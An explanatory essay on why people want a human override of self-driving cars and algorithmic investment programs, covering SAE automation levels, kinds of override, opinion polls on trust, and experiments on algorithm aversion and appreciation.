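# Public distrust of automated decisions in driving and investing, and the demand for human override

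## What an override is, in a car and in a portfolio

Human override is a person's power to overrule an automated system, for example by braking a car that is steering itself or canceling an order that a trading program has placed. Many people who ride in these cars or invest in funds that use these programs want to keep that power, for different reasons, and some want it even when the machine has a better record than a person. The term covers several different acts, from pressing a stop button to selling all of one's shares in a fund.

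In October 2018, a test car from the driverless-taxi company Waymo was steering itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with an employee in the driver's seat. It was travelling at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes when another car began to merge from the left. According to the collision report in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, the employee took control "out of an abundance of caution" and moved into the right-hand lane, where a motorcyclist doing 28 mph was starting to overtake. The motorcycle collided with the Waymo's rear bumper, and the motorcyclist went to hospital. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the software had been tracking the motorcycle all along. In Waymo's simulation, the car slowed down, moved over slightly within its own lane and hit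 nobody. Waymo had a product to defend, so its simulation is slightly weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

Suppose a fund manager's model orders the purchase of an airline's shares because they have become cheap. The manager has read in the morning's news that regulators have grounded the airline's fleet, which the model's data do not yet show, and cancels the order. In a disclosure on PublicNow, a site that carries company documents, one fund reserves the right to make decisions that "deviate from those generated by the Investment Adviser's proprietary models".

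In both cases a person changed an algorithm's decision. An *algorithm* here is any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast or a decision, from a one-line formula to a trained AI model. A *systematic decision* is one that people leave to the algorithm, without changing it case by case. A *discretionary decision* is one that a person makes case by case, with or without an algorithm's advice. An *override* is a human act that stops, replaces or alters what the algorithm would have done in a particular case.

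Overriding a model in a particular case is different from rewriting it, which changes how it handles every later case. According to Covel (2026), an advocate of rule-based trading, the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies had one hard rule: never override the computer. Two of its funds lost 14.39 and 15.6 percent in October 2025, according to Institutional Investor. The firm then debated how its models should treat sudden surges in small-company shares, according to *Renaissance Reconsiders Its "Ignore the Noise" Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*. That debate is compatible with the rule, since a new model applies to every later trade. But a firm that rewrites its model overnight to get out of one bad position has in effect overridden it.

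### Who is driving

The shared vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its J3016 standard, which also appears as ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for overrides.

At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates continuously, but the human is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's role as "You drive, you monitor." Level 2 is *supervised automation*, in which a human driver must watch and be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible for the driving within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers. Level 5 removes the limit on area. Both Level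 4 and Level 5 allow *driverless operation*, meaning driving with no human in the vehicle whose job is to take over.

At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over when alerted. If that person doesn't respond, the car may only stop in its lane. A Level 4 system must reach a low-risk condition by itself, even after a complete power failure. A *safe stop* means halting the vehicle in a low-risk place instead of handing over the driving.

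The standard assigns these roles according to the system's design, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". Product names can obscure these roles. Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as a Level 2 system, but senators complained in the *Letter to NHTSA on FSD and Railroad Crossings*, from Senator Markey's office, that buyers would understandably expect something with that name to recognise the flashing lights at a rail crossing. NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle now for sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention at all times.

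The SAE levels describe who has to drive, but are less good at describing who is allowed to. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* classifies trips by both. On some trips you must drive throughout, and on others you must drive if the car prompts you, either for safety or to reach your destination. On others you never need to drive but may, or you may not drive. Much of the quarrel over override concerns these last two kinds of trip, where no human is needed to drive and the only dispute is whether the human should still have the option.

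### Who is investing

Investing has the same range, but no numbered levels. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) defines discretionary managers as those who rely on human skill for day-to-day investment decisions, and systematic managers as those whose rules a computer carries out "with little or no daily human intervention". CME Group's *Comparing CTA Strategies*, a guide to advisers who trade futures for clients, uses a stricter definition, under which a true systematic trader relies solely on the model's buy and sell signals.

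A fund can use a lot of mathematics without being systematic. When Harvey and colleagues sorted more than 9,000 hedge funds by the wording of their descriptions, they found that the word "quantitative" was nearly useless for telling systematic funds from discretionary ones. It appeared only 1.7 times as often in the descriptions of systematic macro funds as in those of discretionary ones. They instead used words such as "algorithm", "computer" and "statistical". This method is still crude, because a fund's description can mention a computer even if its managers often overrule it.

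Small savers mostly encounter systematic investing through a *robo-adviser*, a service that manages a client's portfolio by algorithm. The client typically answers questions about goals, time horizon and tolerance for losses. The algorithm picks a mix of funds to match, then rebalances the portfolio, buying and selling to keep the mix near its target as prices move.

### Five kinds of override

The least demanding kind of override is *stopping*. A passenger in a driverless taxi presses a button and the car pulls over. At a trading firm, a risk officer, whose job is to limit losses and who places no trades, switches off a program that is behaving oddly. Neither needs to know what the machine should have done instead, so designers can give this power to people with no skill at the task. Stopping can still cause problems, because the car may stop in a bad place and the firm is left holding whatever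 the program had bought.

*Taking over* requires much more of a person, who then has to do the job. In a car, a *takeover* means that a person starts driving in place of the automated system, as Waymo's test driver did. Only someone with access to the controls can do this, so a passenger in a car without a steering wheel cannot. In a fund, the power belongs to the manager, who might suspend the model during a market panic and choose the positions by hand.

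In *adjusting within limits*, the person changes one of the machine's settings while it keeps running. A driver raises the cruising speed while the car keeps steering. A robo-adviser's client, after a bad month, moves the risk setting from "balanced" to "cautious" and the algorithm picks a new mix of investments. The designer sets the limits, which are sometimes very wide. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight past the end of a residential street at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reported that the software was on and that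 the driver had also "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which makes it hard to say whether he or the car was driving.

*Choosing case by case* means that the algorithm proposes and a person accepts or refuses each time. The fund manager with the airline shares works this way, as does a driver whose car suggests a lane change and waits for a tap on the indicator. In driverless operation, staff in an office can make the choice by answering queries from the car or suggesting a path. This is *remote assistance*. SAE's standard separates it from remote driving, in which a person drives the car from a distance, as Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* notes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla's claims, counts five interventions by remote operators in recent crash reports and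 argues that they put the company's claim to Level 4 in doubt. The count alone can't settle that, because a Level 4 car can receive remote advice while driving itself, as long as it doesn't need a remote driver to keep it safe.

The last kind is *leaving the system altogether*. A car owner switches the feature off for good, or a traveller books a taxi with a human driver. Many investors have no other override. One example is the Campbell Strategic Allocation Fund, a futures fund that trades by model and raised about $6.1 billion before it closed to new money in 2012. Its annual report for 2021 gives the manager, Campbell & Company, sole discretion to add or drop models. Investors see results monthly and cannot review the holdings day by day. Holders of more than half the units can vote to dissolve the fund, but a single investor who dislikes a trade can only redeem at the end of the month.

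### Doubt, refusal and the wish to overrule

People who say they do not trust a machine may mean that they doubt it works well, that they will not use it, or that they want a way to overrule it. These attitudes often occur together, and surveys and headlines tend to combine them, but a person can hold any one without the other two.

The astronauts of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, wanted an override. Collins recounts in *Algorithm aversion* that the capsule flew largely by itself, and that a chimpanzee named Ham had already made the trip without trouble. The seven astronauts, all test pilots, were willing to fly in it, but they disliked having a job that a chimpanzee could do. Collins presents this as their main objection and hardly mentions worry about faulty machinery. They asked for a window and control of the rocket, and got only the window. They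 also got a manual override for the thrusters and for re-entry, while the automatic systems stayed in place.

Careful clients ordinarily doubt an automated system without refusing to use it or asking for a say in its decisions. Campbell & Company, for example, warns its investors that its models may have material flaws, and that a successful model may become outdated before anyone at the firm notices. A client can believe both warnings, still buy a modest holding, and be content to leave the trades alone.

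Investors can also refuse automation without wanting an override. Harvey and colleagues report that some of the world's largest investors in hedge funds avoid systematic funds partly or entirely. Two of the reasons they have heard concern poor returns, and the others are that the funds are hard to understand, less transparent, and all alike. An institution that stays away for that last reason may think the models are sound but want more variety in its portfolio, and it has no use for an override on a fund it does not own. Harvey and colleagues connect all these reasons with *algorithm aversion*, a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs as well or better. Applying that term to a complaint about transparency seems too broad. It may also be relevant that all four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds.

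Even people who build such systems trust some kinds more than others. Martin Lueck, an early architect of systematic trading, has made his career with models, but he is reluctant to rely on one if he cannot follow why it takes a position, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*.

### Four possible results

Each chance to override ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the machine was right and whether the person stepped in. "Right" here means only that leaving the machine alone would have turned out well.

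| | The person intervenes | The person does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | A needless override. The test driver changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist; a manager cancels a trade that would have made money. | Nothing happens. The car arrives; the trade pays. |
| **The machine is wrong** | A rescue. The driver gets the car clear of a train; a manager cancels a trade that would have lost money. | A missed error. The car runs a stop sign; a faulty model goes on trading. |

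In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026), a Texas owner says he was waiting at a crossing, with the arm down and the lights flashing, when his Tesla drove through the barrier on FSD. He says he pressed the accelerator and outran the train. He also says he had driven more than 40,000 miles with Tesla's driver assistance and that it had never let him down before. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field, and that Tesla's own data show its driver assistance was on.

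Two measures follow from the table. The *hit rate* is the share of the machine's errors that the human overrides, and the *false override rate* is the share of its correct decisions that the human overrides. They have to be read together, because a driver who overrode every decision would have a perfect hit rate and the worst possible false override rate. Neither measure accounts for the harm or financial loss from each result, which determines whether an override is worth having, and neither accounts for whether the human's correction was worse than the machine's error.

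Placing real cases in the table is hard because an override removes the evidence of what the machine would have done. Waymo therefore runs a simulation each time a human takes control. Nobody can place the Katy crash with confidence, because the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause and its preliminary account leaves open what the software would have done at the end of the street. Investors can use later prices to work out what a cancelled trade would have earned, but they have to decide when to look. One of the Renaissance funds that fell sharply in October 2025 rebounded strongly in November. A client who judged its models at the end of October would have put them in the bottom row of the table, but might have felt less sure a month later.

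## What people say about trust and manual control

In February and March 2026, researchers asked 8,567 adults across the United States about self-driving cars for the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey. Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University report in *America meets the self-driving car* that about a quarter would feel comfortable riding alone in one. The share was nearly 72 percent among people who had already ridden in a self-driving car and 21 percent among those who had not. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had never ridden in one were about as likely to want this as people who had.

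Trust in the car and the wish to override it look like separate attitudes. Riders were roughly three times as likely as non-riders to think AI-powered transport more reliable, yet they wanted manual control just as often, which suggests that distrust isn't the only reason people want it. If 72 percent of riders are comfortable and about 75 percent want manual control, then at least 47 percent of riders are comfortable and still want it. That is at least about two in three of the comfortable riders.

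However, the statement about manual control was easy to agree with. Hardly anyone wants to sit helpless in a failing car, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements in general. They also did not have to pay for a steering wheel, promise to watch the road, or consider that a panicked takeover might cause a crash. Some may have had only a stop button in mind. Three in four also thought that communities should have a say in the use of AI in transport, and riding made no difference to that answer either. Both answers may express a general feeling that people should have a say over machines, more than any intention to take the wheel.

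### Does riding make people comfortable?

The riders chose to ride, and people who already felt comfortable with self-driving cars were presumably more likely to do so. A ride or two might therefore not make the other 93 percent as comfortable as the riders. Riders also differ from non-riders in education and age. About 18 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. The share was 13 percent among adults aged 25 to 44 and 1 percent among those aged 65 and over. Younger and more educated people also report more comfort with these cars.

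The survey could have found the same gap even if riding had never changed anybody's mind. That would happen if about 20 percent of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with just under 3 percent of everyone else. Those rates are believable for a new taxi service that nobody has to use. An uneventful trip probably does reassure some people, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show how many.

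*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

Some people who say they have ridden in a self-driving car are mistaken. In *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* (2026), Moran reports that 11.5 percent of 1,000 UK residents said they had been in one, but only 6 percent actually had. The error may be smaller in the United States, where several cities have self-driving services, though people there could easily mistakenly count a ride in a friend's Tesla with Full Self-Driving switched on.

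To find out whether riding in a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) changes minds, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after a ride, and preferably assign free rides by lottery. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) does not cover rides, but it reports which level of automation 316 drivers said they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. About 35 percent moved to a lower level and 23 percent to a higher one. Some drift towards the middle was inevitable, because people who start at Level 5 (full automation) can only move down and those who start at Level 0 (no automation) can only move up. That does not easily explain why more people moved down than up. The foundation cautions that this small group may not represent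 the country, but the group evidently did not become keener on full automation as robotaxis arrived in several cities.

### Trust in cars that still need a driver

The foundation's full survey covers about 2,000 drivers a year. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust that the technology would make a crash less likely rose for Level 2 systems and fell for Levels 4 and 5. These drivers were better informed than most poll respondents because they first watched a video on the levels, and the foundation excluded anyone who still understood little afterward.

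Drivers' attitudes improved toward automation that leaves them in charge and worsened toward automation that does not. This could reflect a wish for control, but familiarity explains it about as well. Most newer cars can already stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, while few people have used a robotaxi and many have read about one driving past a stopped school bus. Drivers also worried more about malfunctions than about lack of control. In 2025, 47 percent were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, compared with 33 percent about lack of control. At Level 5, 81 percent were concerned about malfunctions.

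Trains are an exception. Over the same years, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains, and less comfortable with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars. Passengers have never driven the train, so automating it takes no control away from them, and running on rails must also help. Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains too, especially with a staff member on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. The staff member gives passengers no control, so perhaps some people who ask for a human override mainly want a human present.

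### Why the polls give different numbers

The share of people who seem to accept driverless cars ranges from 13 percent to more than a third, depending on who asks and how. The lowest figure comes from the American motoring association AAA, which surveyed 888 US drivers in January 2025. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that trust had risen from 9 percent a year earlier, a change close to the smallest that a sample of that size can detect. The car news site InsideEVs gives the full split between trusting, afraid and unsure. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,112 US adult citizens in May. Internationally, Ipsos (2026) covered 31 countries, and *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used data collected in 29 countries in 2024.

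| Poll | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batur and Pendyala, US adults | Comfort riding alone, on a five-point scale | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| Bishop, US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| InsideEVs on AAA, US drivers | Whether they trust self-driving cars, fear them or are unsure | 13% trust, 61% afraid, 26% unsure |
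| YouGov, US citizens | "How safe or unsafe would you feel" as a passenger | 29% safe, 61% unsafe |
| Ipsos, 31 countries | Feeling safe riding in a self-driving car | 36% safe, 36% unsafe |
| Bautista and colleagues, 29 countries | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 57% uncomfortable |

Some of these disagreements disappear when the answers are grouped the same way. Pew's 7 percent leaves out people who would be "somewhat" comfortable. Including them raises it to 23 percent, close to Batur and Pendyala's 25 percent. Grouping probably also explains much of the difference between riders in the two surveys, where 40 percent were comfortable in one and 72 percent in the other.

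Other differences are real, because the questions are about different things. A person can be unafraid of a car without being ready to say they trust it, and AAA's respondents could also say they were unsure. "Comfort" covers more than the driving. Only 16 percent of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would be comfortable sharing a self-driving car with strangers, a low figure that presumably reflects worry about the strangers.

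The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. But Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons most fear job losses, which an override would not address. The comparison in that headline also covers only eight countries. Bautista and colleagues found the most concern in the Philippines, and calculated that only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes is between countries, while the rest is among people in the same country.

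People raise other concerns when asked whether self-driving cars should be on local streets at all. In June 2026, YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority and found that 29 percent supported introducing robotaxis and 42 percent opposed it. The most common concern, at 48 percent, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, followed by technical failure at 39 percent. Texans were more favourable. In a June 2026 poll, they supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*. Wanting companies to be accountable does not necessarily mean wanting to drive the cars oneself.

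### Most people think the human is the better driver

In its May poll, YouGov asked a question that was missing from the comfort surveys: "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" Sixty-five percent chose a car driven by an average person and 7 percent chose a driverless car. When the human driver was the respondent, 72 percent chose the human, so an inflated view of their own driving adds only seven points.

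This affects whether the wish for an override counts as algorithm aversion. Someone who wants to be able to take the wheel because they believe the car drives worse than a human is acting sensibly on that belief. The belief can be checked against crash records, and if it is false, correcting it might change that person's mind. It would not change the minds of the riders who are comfortable with the car but want an override anyway.

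Many people also expect self-driving cars to improve. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable about them but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven cars, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. Americans are more divided. When asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, 34 percent chose a car driven by an average person and 30 percent chose a driverless one.

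A survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers came closest to asking about a disagreement between person and machine. Huseyin (2025), in *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, reports that 73 percent would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. This figure measures confidence in one's own judgement, which is different from what the other surveys measured when they found that 72 percent of Americans think their own driving is safer and that three in four respondents want manual control.

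### What people do

In YouGov's May poll, 4 percent of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, and another 32 percent said they definitely or probably would if they had the opportunity. Lack of opportunity may explain most of that gap, since only 19 percent said driverless taxis were available where they lived. About one in six of those people had taken a ride, but that proportion is rough because it represents only about 30 riders.

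Pew puts the share of adults who have ridden in a driverless car at 5 percent, and Batur and Pendyala put it at 7 percent. That would mean between 13 and 19 million Americans, a large number for a service available in only a handful of cities. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, few people ride. University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 residents there between February and May 2026. Only 5 percent had recently used a driverless ride service, and most were sceptical of its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The county is enormous, and many residents probably live outside the area where robotaxis pick people up.

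People who are willing to ride in a robotaxi may still prefer a human driver. In another YouGov poll, 78 percent of Americans said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same, and YouGov found that 85 percent of Britons would too. Price and convenience are rarely the same, so a person who prefers human drivers might still take the robotaxi because it arrives sooner, or because nobody expects a tip, the advantage Americans named most often in May.

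Attitudes and use can move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while their willingness to consider using it grew. People evidently don't need to feel comfortable to ride. About 28 percent of Batur and Pendyala's riders did not say they would be comfortable riding alone, although a few of them may have tried it once and hated it.

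The wish for manual control predicts almost nothing about who has ridden in a driverless taxi, where passengers cannot take the wheel. If the wish kept people out of these taxis, it should be less common among riders than among everyone else, but it is about equally common in both groups. Most riders want an override, and many got into a car without one. Their wish seems sincere, but it was not a condition of use for them. That could change if a widely reported crash made the lack of an override feel important.

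### Investors

None of these pollsters asked about money, so their results may not apply to it. Bautista and colleagues stress that people judge each use of AI separately, and that someone who welcomes software that assists surgeons may still refuse to ride in a driverless car. A driver fears injury within seconds, while a saver fears a loss that may take months to appear and might reverse.

There is less evidence about investors, especially on whether they want a person to review an algorithm's trades or to have the final say. Harvey and colleagues had heard complaints about systematic funds from large institutions, so those complaints cannot show how many ordinary savers would agree.

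Investors' choice of funds is some guide to how much control they will give up. Investors in the Campbell futures fund, like robotaxi passengers, handed over the individual decisions but kept the right to leave. Some, though, may have bought the fund for its past returns without thinking much about who or what was choosing the trades.

A robo-adviser's assets under management are a poor measure of trust. They grow when share prices rise, even if no new clients sign up, and one rich client can outweigh hundreds of small savers. The number of robotaxi trips is a poor measure for a similar reason, because one commuter can account for hundreds of them. Robo-adviser clients also keep some manual control, since they can still change their risk setting.

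A poll about investing would therefore need to be more specific than the question about manual control in a car. It could describe a program that is about to sell a client's shares during a crash, then ask separately whether the client would want to be able to stop the sale and whether someone at the firm should approve it first. Clients who want to be able to stop the sale are asking for personal control, while those who only want someone at the firm to approve it may be content to leave the decision to another person.

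## Algorithm aversion and the reaction to machine errors

Most Americans believe that an average person is safer to ride with than a driverless car. Whether their preference for a human driver is algorithm aversion depends on how well the car drives and what they know about that. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish a strong form of aversion from softer ones. In the strong form, people prefer a human even though the algorithm generally does better. This isn't always a mistake, because an algorithm that does better on average can do worse in a particular case. In the weak form, people prefer a human when nobody has shown which is better. Researchers sometimes use the term even when humans outperform the algorithm, but Sunstein and Gaffe note that people seem to be right to prefer a human in that case.

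Sunstein and Gaffe list five explanations for algorithm aversion: a desire for agency, moral or emotional unease, a belief that some experts have knowledge no algorithm can use, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and "asymmetrical forgiveness", which means that people react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human's. The best-known experiments support this last explanation.

### Betting on a model or on oneself

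Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularised the term with the five experiments in their article *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton business school played admissions officers. They read real MBA students' application details, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years on. The researchers had also built a statistical model that predicted this success from the same information.

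The study randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group had no practice round. The other three practiced on 15 applicants and learned each student's true percentile. One of these groups saw how far off their own forecasts were, one saw the model's forecasts, and one saw both. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The choice applied to all ten applicants, so participants could not follow the model and overrule it only when it looked wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that people are more willing to use a model when they can change its forecasts.

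Betting on the model was the better choice in every group. In the paid forecasts, the model was off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants by almost 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

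The researchers then tried a task in which the model had a much bigger advantage. In two experiments, about 1,450 people recruited online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by a little over four ranks on average and the participants by more than eight. Again, people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

The drop was smaller in the airline experiments. The paper's test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between watching both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first admissions experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop among people who had seen the model perform better could have been due to chance. People may therefore give some weight to how much better a machine is, although the difference could also arise because the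 two tasks used different groups of people.

Participants thought the model more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. Some psychologists had suggested the opposite, that people choose humans because they hope for a perfect forecast and think a formula cannot give one. In the larger airline experiment, among people who rated the model's chances of perfection above their own, the share who bet on it fell from 63 percent of those who had not watched it to 55 percent of those who had, still a majority.

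In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. As in the previous experiments, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the aversion. But people were more willing overall to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

### Why the machine's mistakes counted for more

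After the paid round of the first admissions experiment, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What participants saw in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had watched the model were about as confident in it as in themselves, but most bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, a majority of those with equal confidence in both chose the human. People chose the model only when they were clearly more confident in it, and watching it make mistakes was enough to remove that extra confidence.

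Some of the loss of confidence in the model was justified. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time, but the bonuses it earned imply that the actual rate was about 18 percent. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28 percent, which was closer but still too high. They misjudged how the model compared with them, because their own forecasts came that close only about 14 percent of the time.

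People noticed their own mistakes but seem to have excused them more readily than the model's. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had practised by themselves expected to get 8. Both estimates were about half as high, but still far above the true figures of 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. Watching the model lowered confidence in it from 3.75 to 3.34, while practising hardly changed people's confidence in themselves, which went from 2.92 to 2.78.

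Abandoning a model after seeing it err would be reasonable if people improve and formulas don't. In four of the experiments, participants rated the human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. For admissions, they also thought humans were better at detecting exceptions and treating each student individually, but they saw no such advantage in ranking states. They rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. The experiments did not test whether these beliefs caused anyone to abandon the model.

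If the beliefs were right, one bad forecast from a fixed formula would be a reason to expect more, while a person might do better next time. In these experiments people did not do better. All 206 participants in the second admissions experiment practised with feedback on every applicant. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid round, compared with 22.6 for the model in both.

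The belief that machines cannot learn from mistakes is no longer true as a general rule. The model researchers used in 2015 was a formula fitted to past data, but developers in 2026 can retrain the software in a car or a trading fund after it fails. The belief can still be true of a particular machine for a time. A car that misjudges a junction in the morning may well misjudge it again that evening, because its software usually changes only when the company releases an update. That update can then improve every car in the fleet, while a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. After a machine's error, it therefore matters whether the company has found and fixed the cause, which a passenger cannot easily check.

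The belief about exceptions was selective even in 2015, and it remains partly true. A trained model can recognise unusual combinations that a short formula would miss, if its data contain them. But the fund manager who cancelled the airline order knew something that was not in the model's data. People may also need to reconsider the machine's reputation for consistency, because a chatbot, unlike a fixed formula, can give different answers to the same question.

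### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's, a tendency called *algorithm appreciation*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the actual weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

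The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, which is the change in a person's guess divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. If someone guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153, the weight is 50 percent. On average, the weight was 45 percent when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people.

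The same thing happened when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

These results are compatible with the admissions experiments because Logg and colleagues never told participants how accurate the advice had been. They point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not yet seen any results also either preferred the model or were indifferent.

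The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. In a version of the airline task without practice, 88 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own. YouGov's driving poll showed a smaller difference in the same direction when respondents themselves were the human driver. The 88 percent figure probably overstates how readily people would give up a professional's advice, because the instructions described the model as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, while the alternative estimate came from an anonymous stranger.

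Experts were less open to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the same person's weight and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

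The professionals also discounted human advice, so this looks more like confidence in their own judgement than a dislike of algorithms. The finding about accuracy rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance to sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions came in the last days of 2016, so a forecaster who ignored the advice may have been more accurate.

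People can give an algorithm more weight than they give a stranger and still use it too little. In a further experiment, participants who were told that an algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people moved their own guesses an average of 34 percent of the way toward it. Those who received the guess of one randomly chosen person moved 24 percent of the way. Logg and colleagues calculate that the first group should have adopted the advice entirely and the second should have moved halfway, so people underused the algorithm's advice more than the stranger's.

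### When nobody can forecast well

People might prefer a human forecaster even if they do not dislike machines, because of how they feel about errors of different sizes. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, summarises this explanation from Dietvorst and Bharti (2020). People become less sensitive to errors as the errors grow, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 5 points matters more to them than the difference between being off by 20 and being off by 25. They may then accept a riskier and less accurate human, especially if they do not expect the algorithm to be nearly perfect.

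Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 points the other half. The person's average error is 12 points, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3.2 units of displeasure each time and the person causes only 2.4 on average. Someone who feels this way would choose the person for the chance of a perfect forecast.

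This should matter most where outcomes are hard to predict, as in the stock market, because a model that cannot come close to perfection is unlikely to make an unexpectedly good prediction. A machine can more easily look perfect at driving, since most trips end without incident. The explanation fits the 2015 experiments less well, because participants in them thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right.

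A related bias appears when people repeatedly choose between advisers. In the first of five experiments in *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants leaned towards the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Clients who choose this way could abandon an investment model that loses a little in most months but more than recovers those losses in a few very good ones.

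### Do investors avoid algorithms?

Germann and Merkle (2023) found no algorithm aversion in an investing experiment that paid participants according to their results. If every visible mistake drove people away, aversion should be especially strong in investing, because investors see even profitable models make many losing trades. As Antoniou recounts, participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm to handle their investments, and focused mainly on returns. Such investors would presumably leave either an algorithm or a human manager after a bad year.

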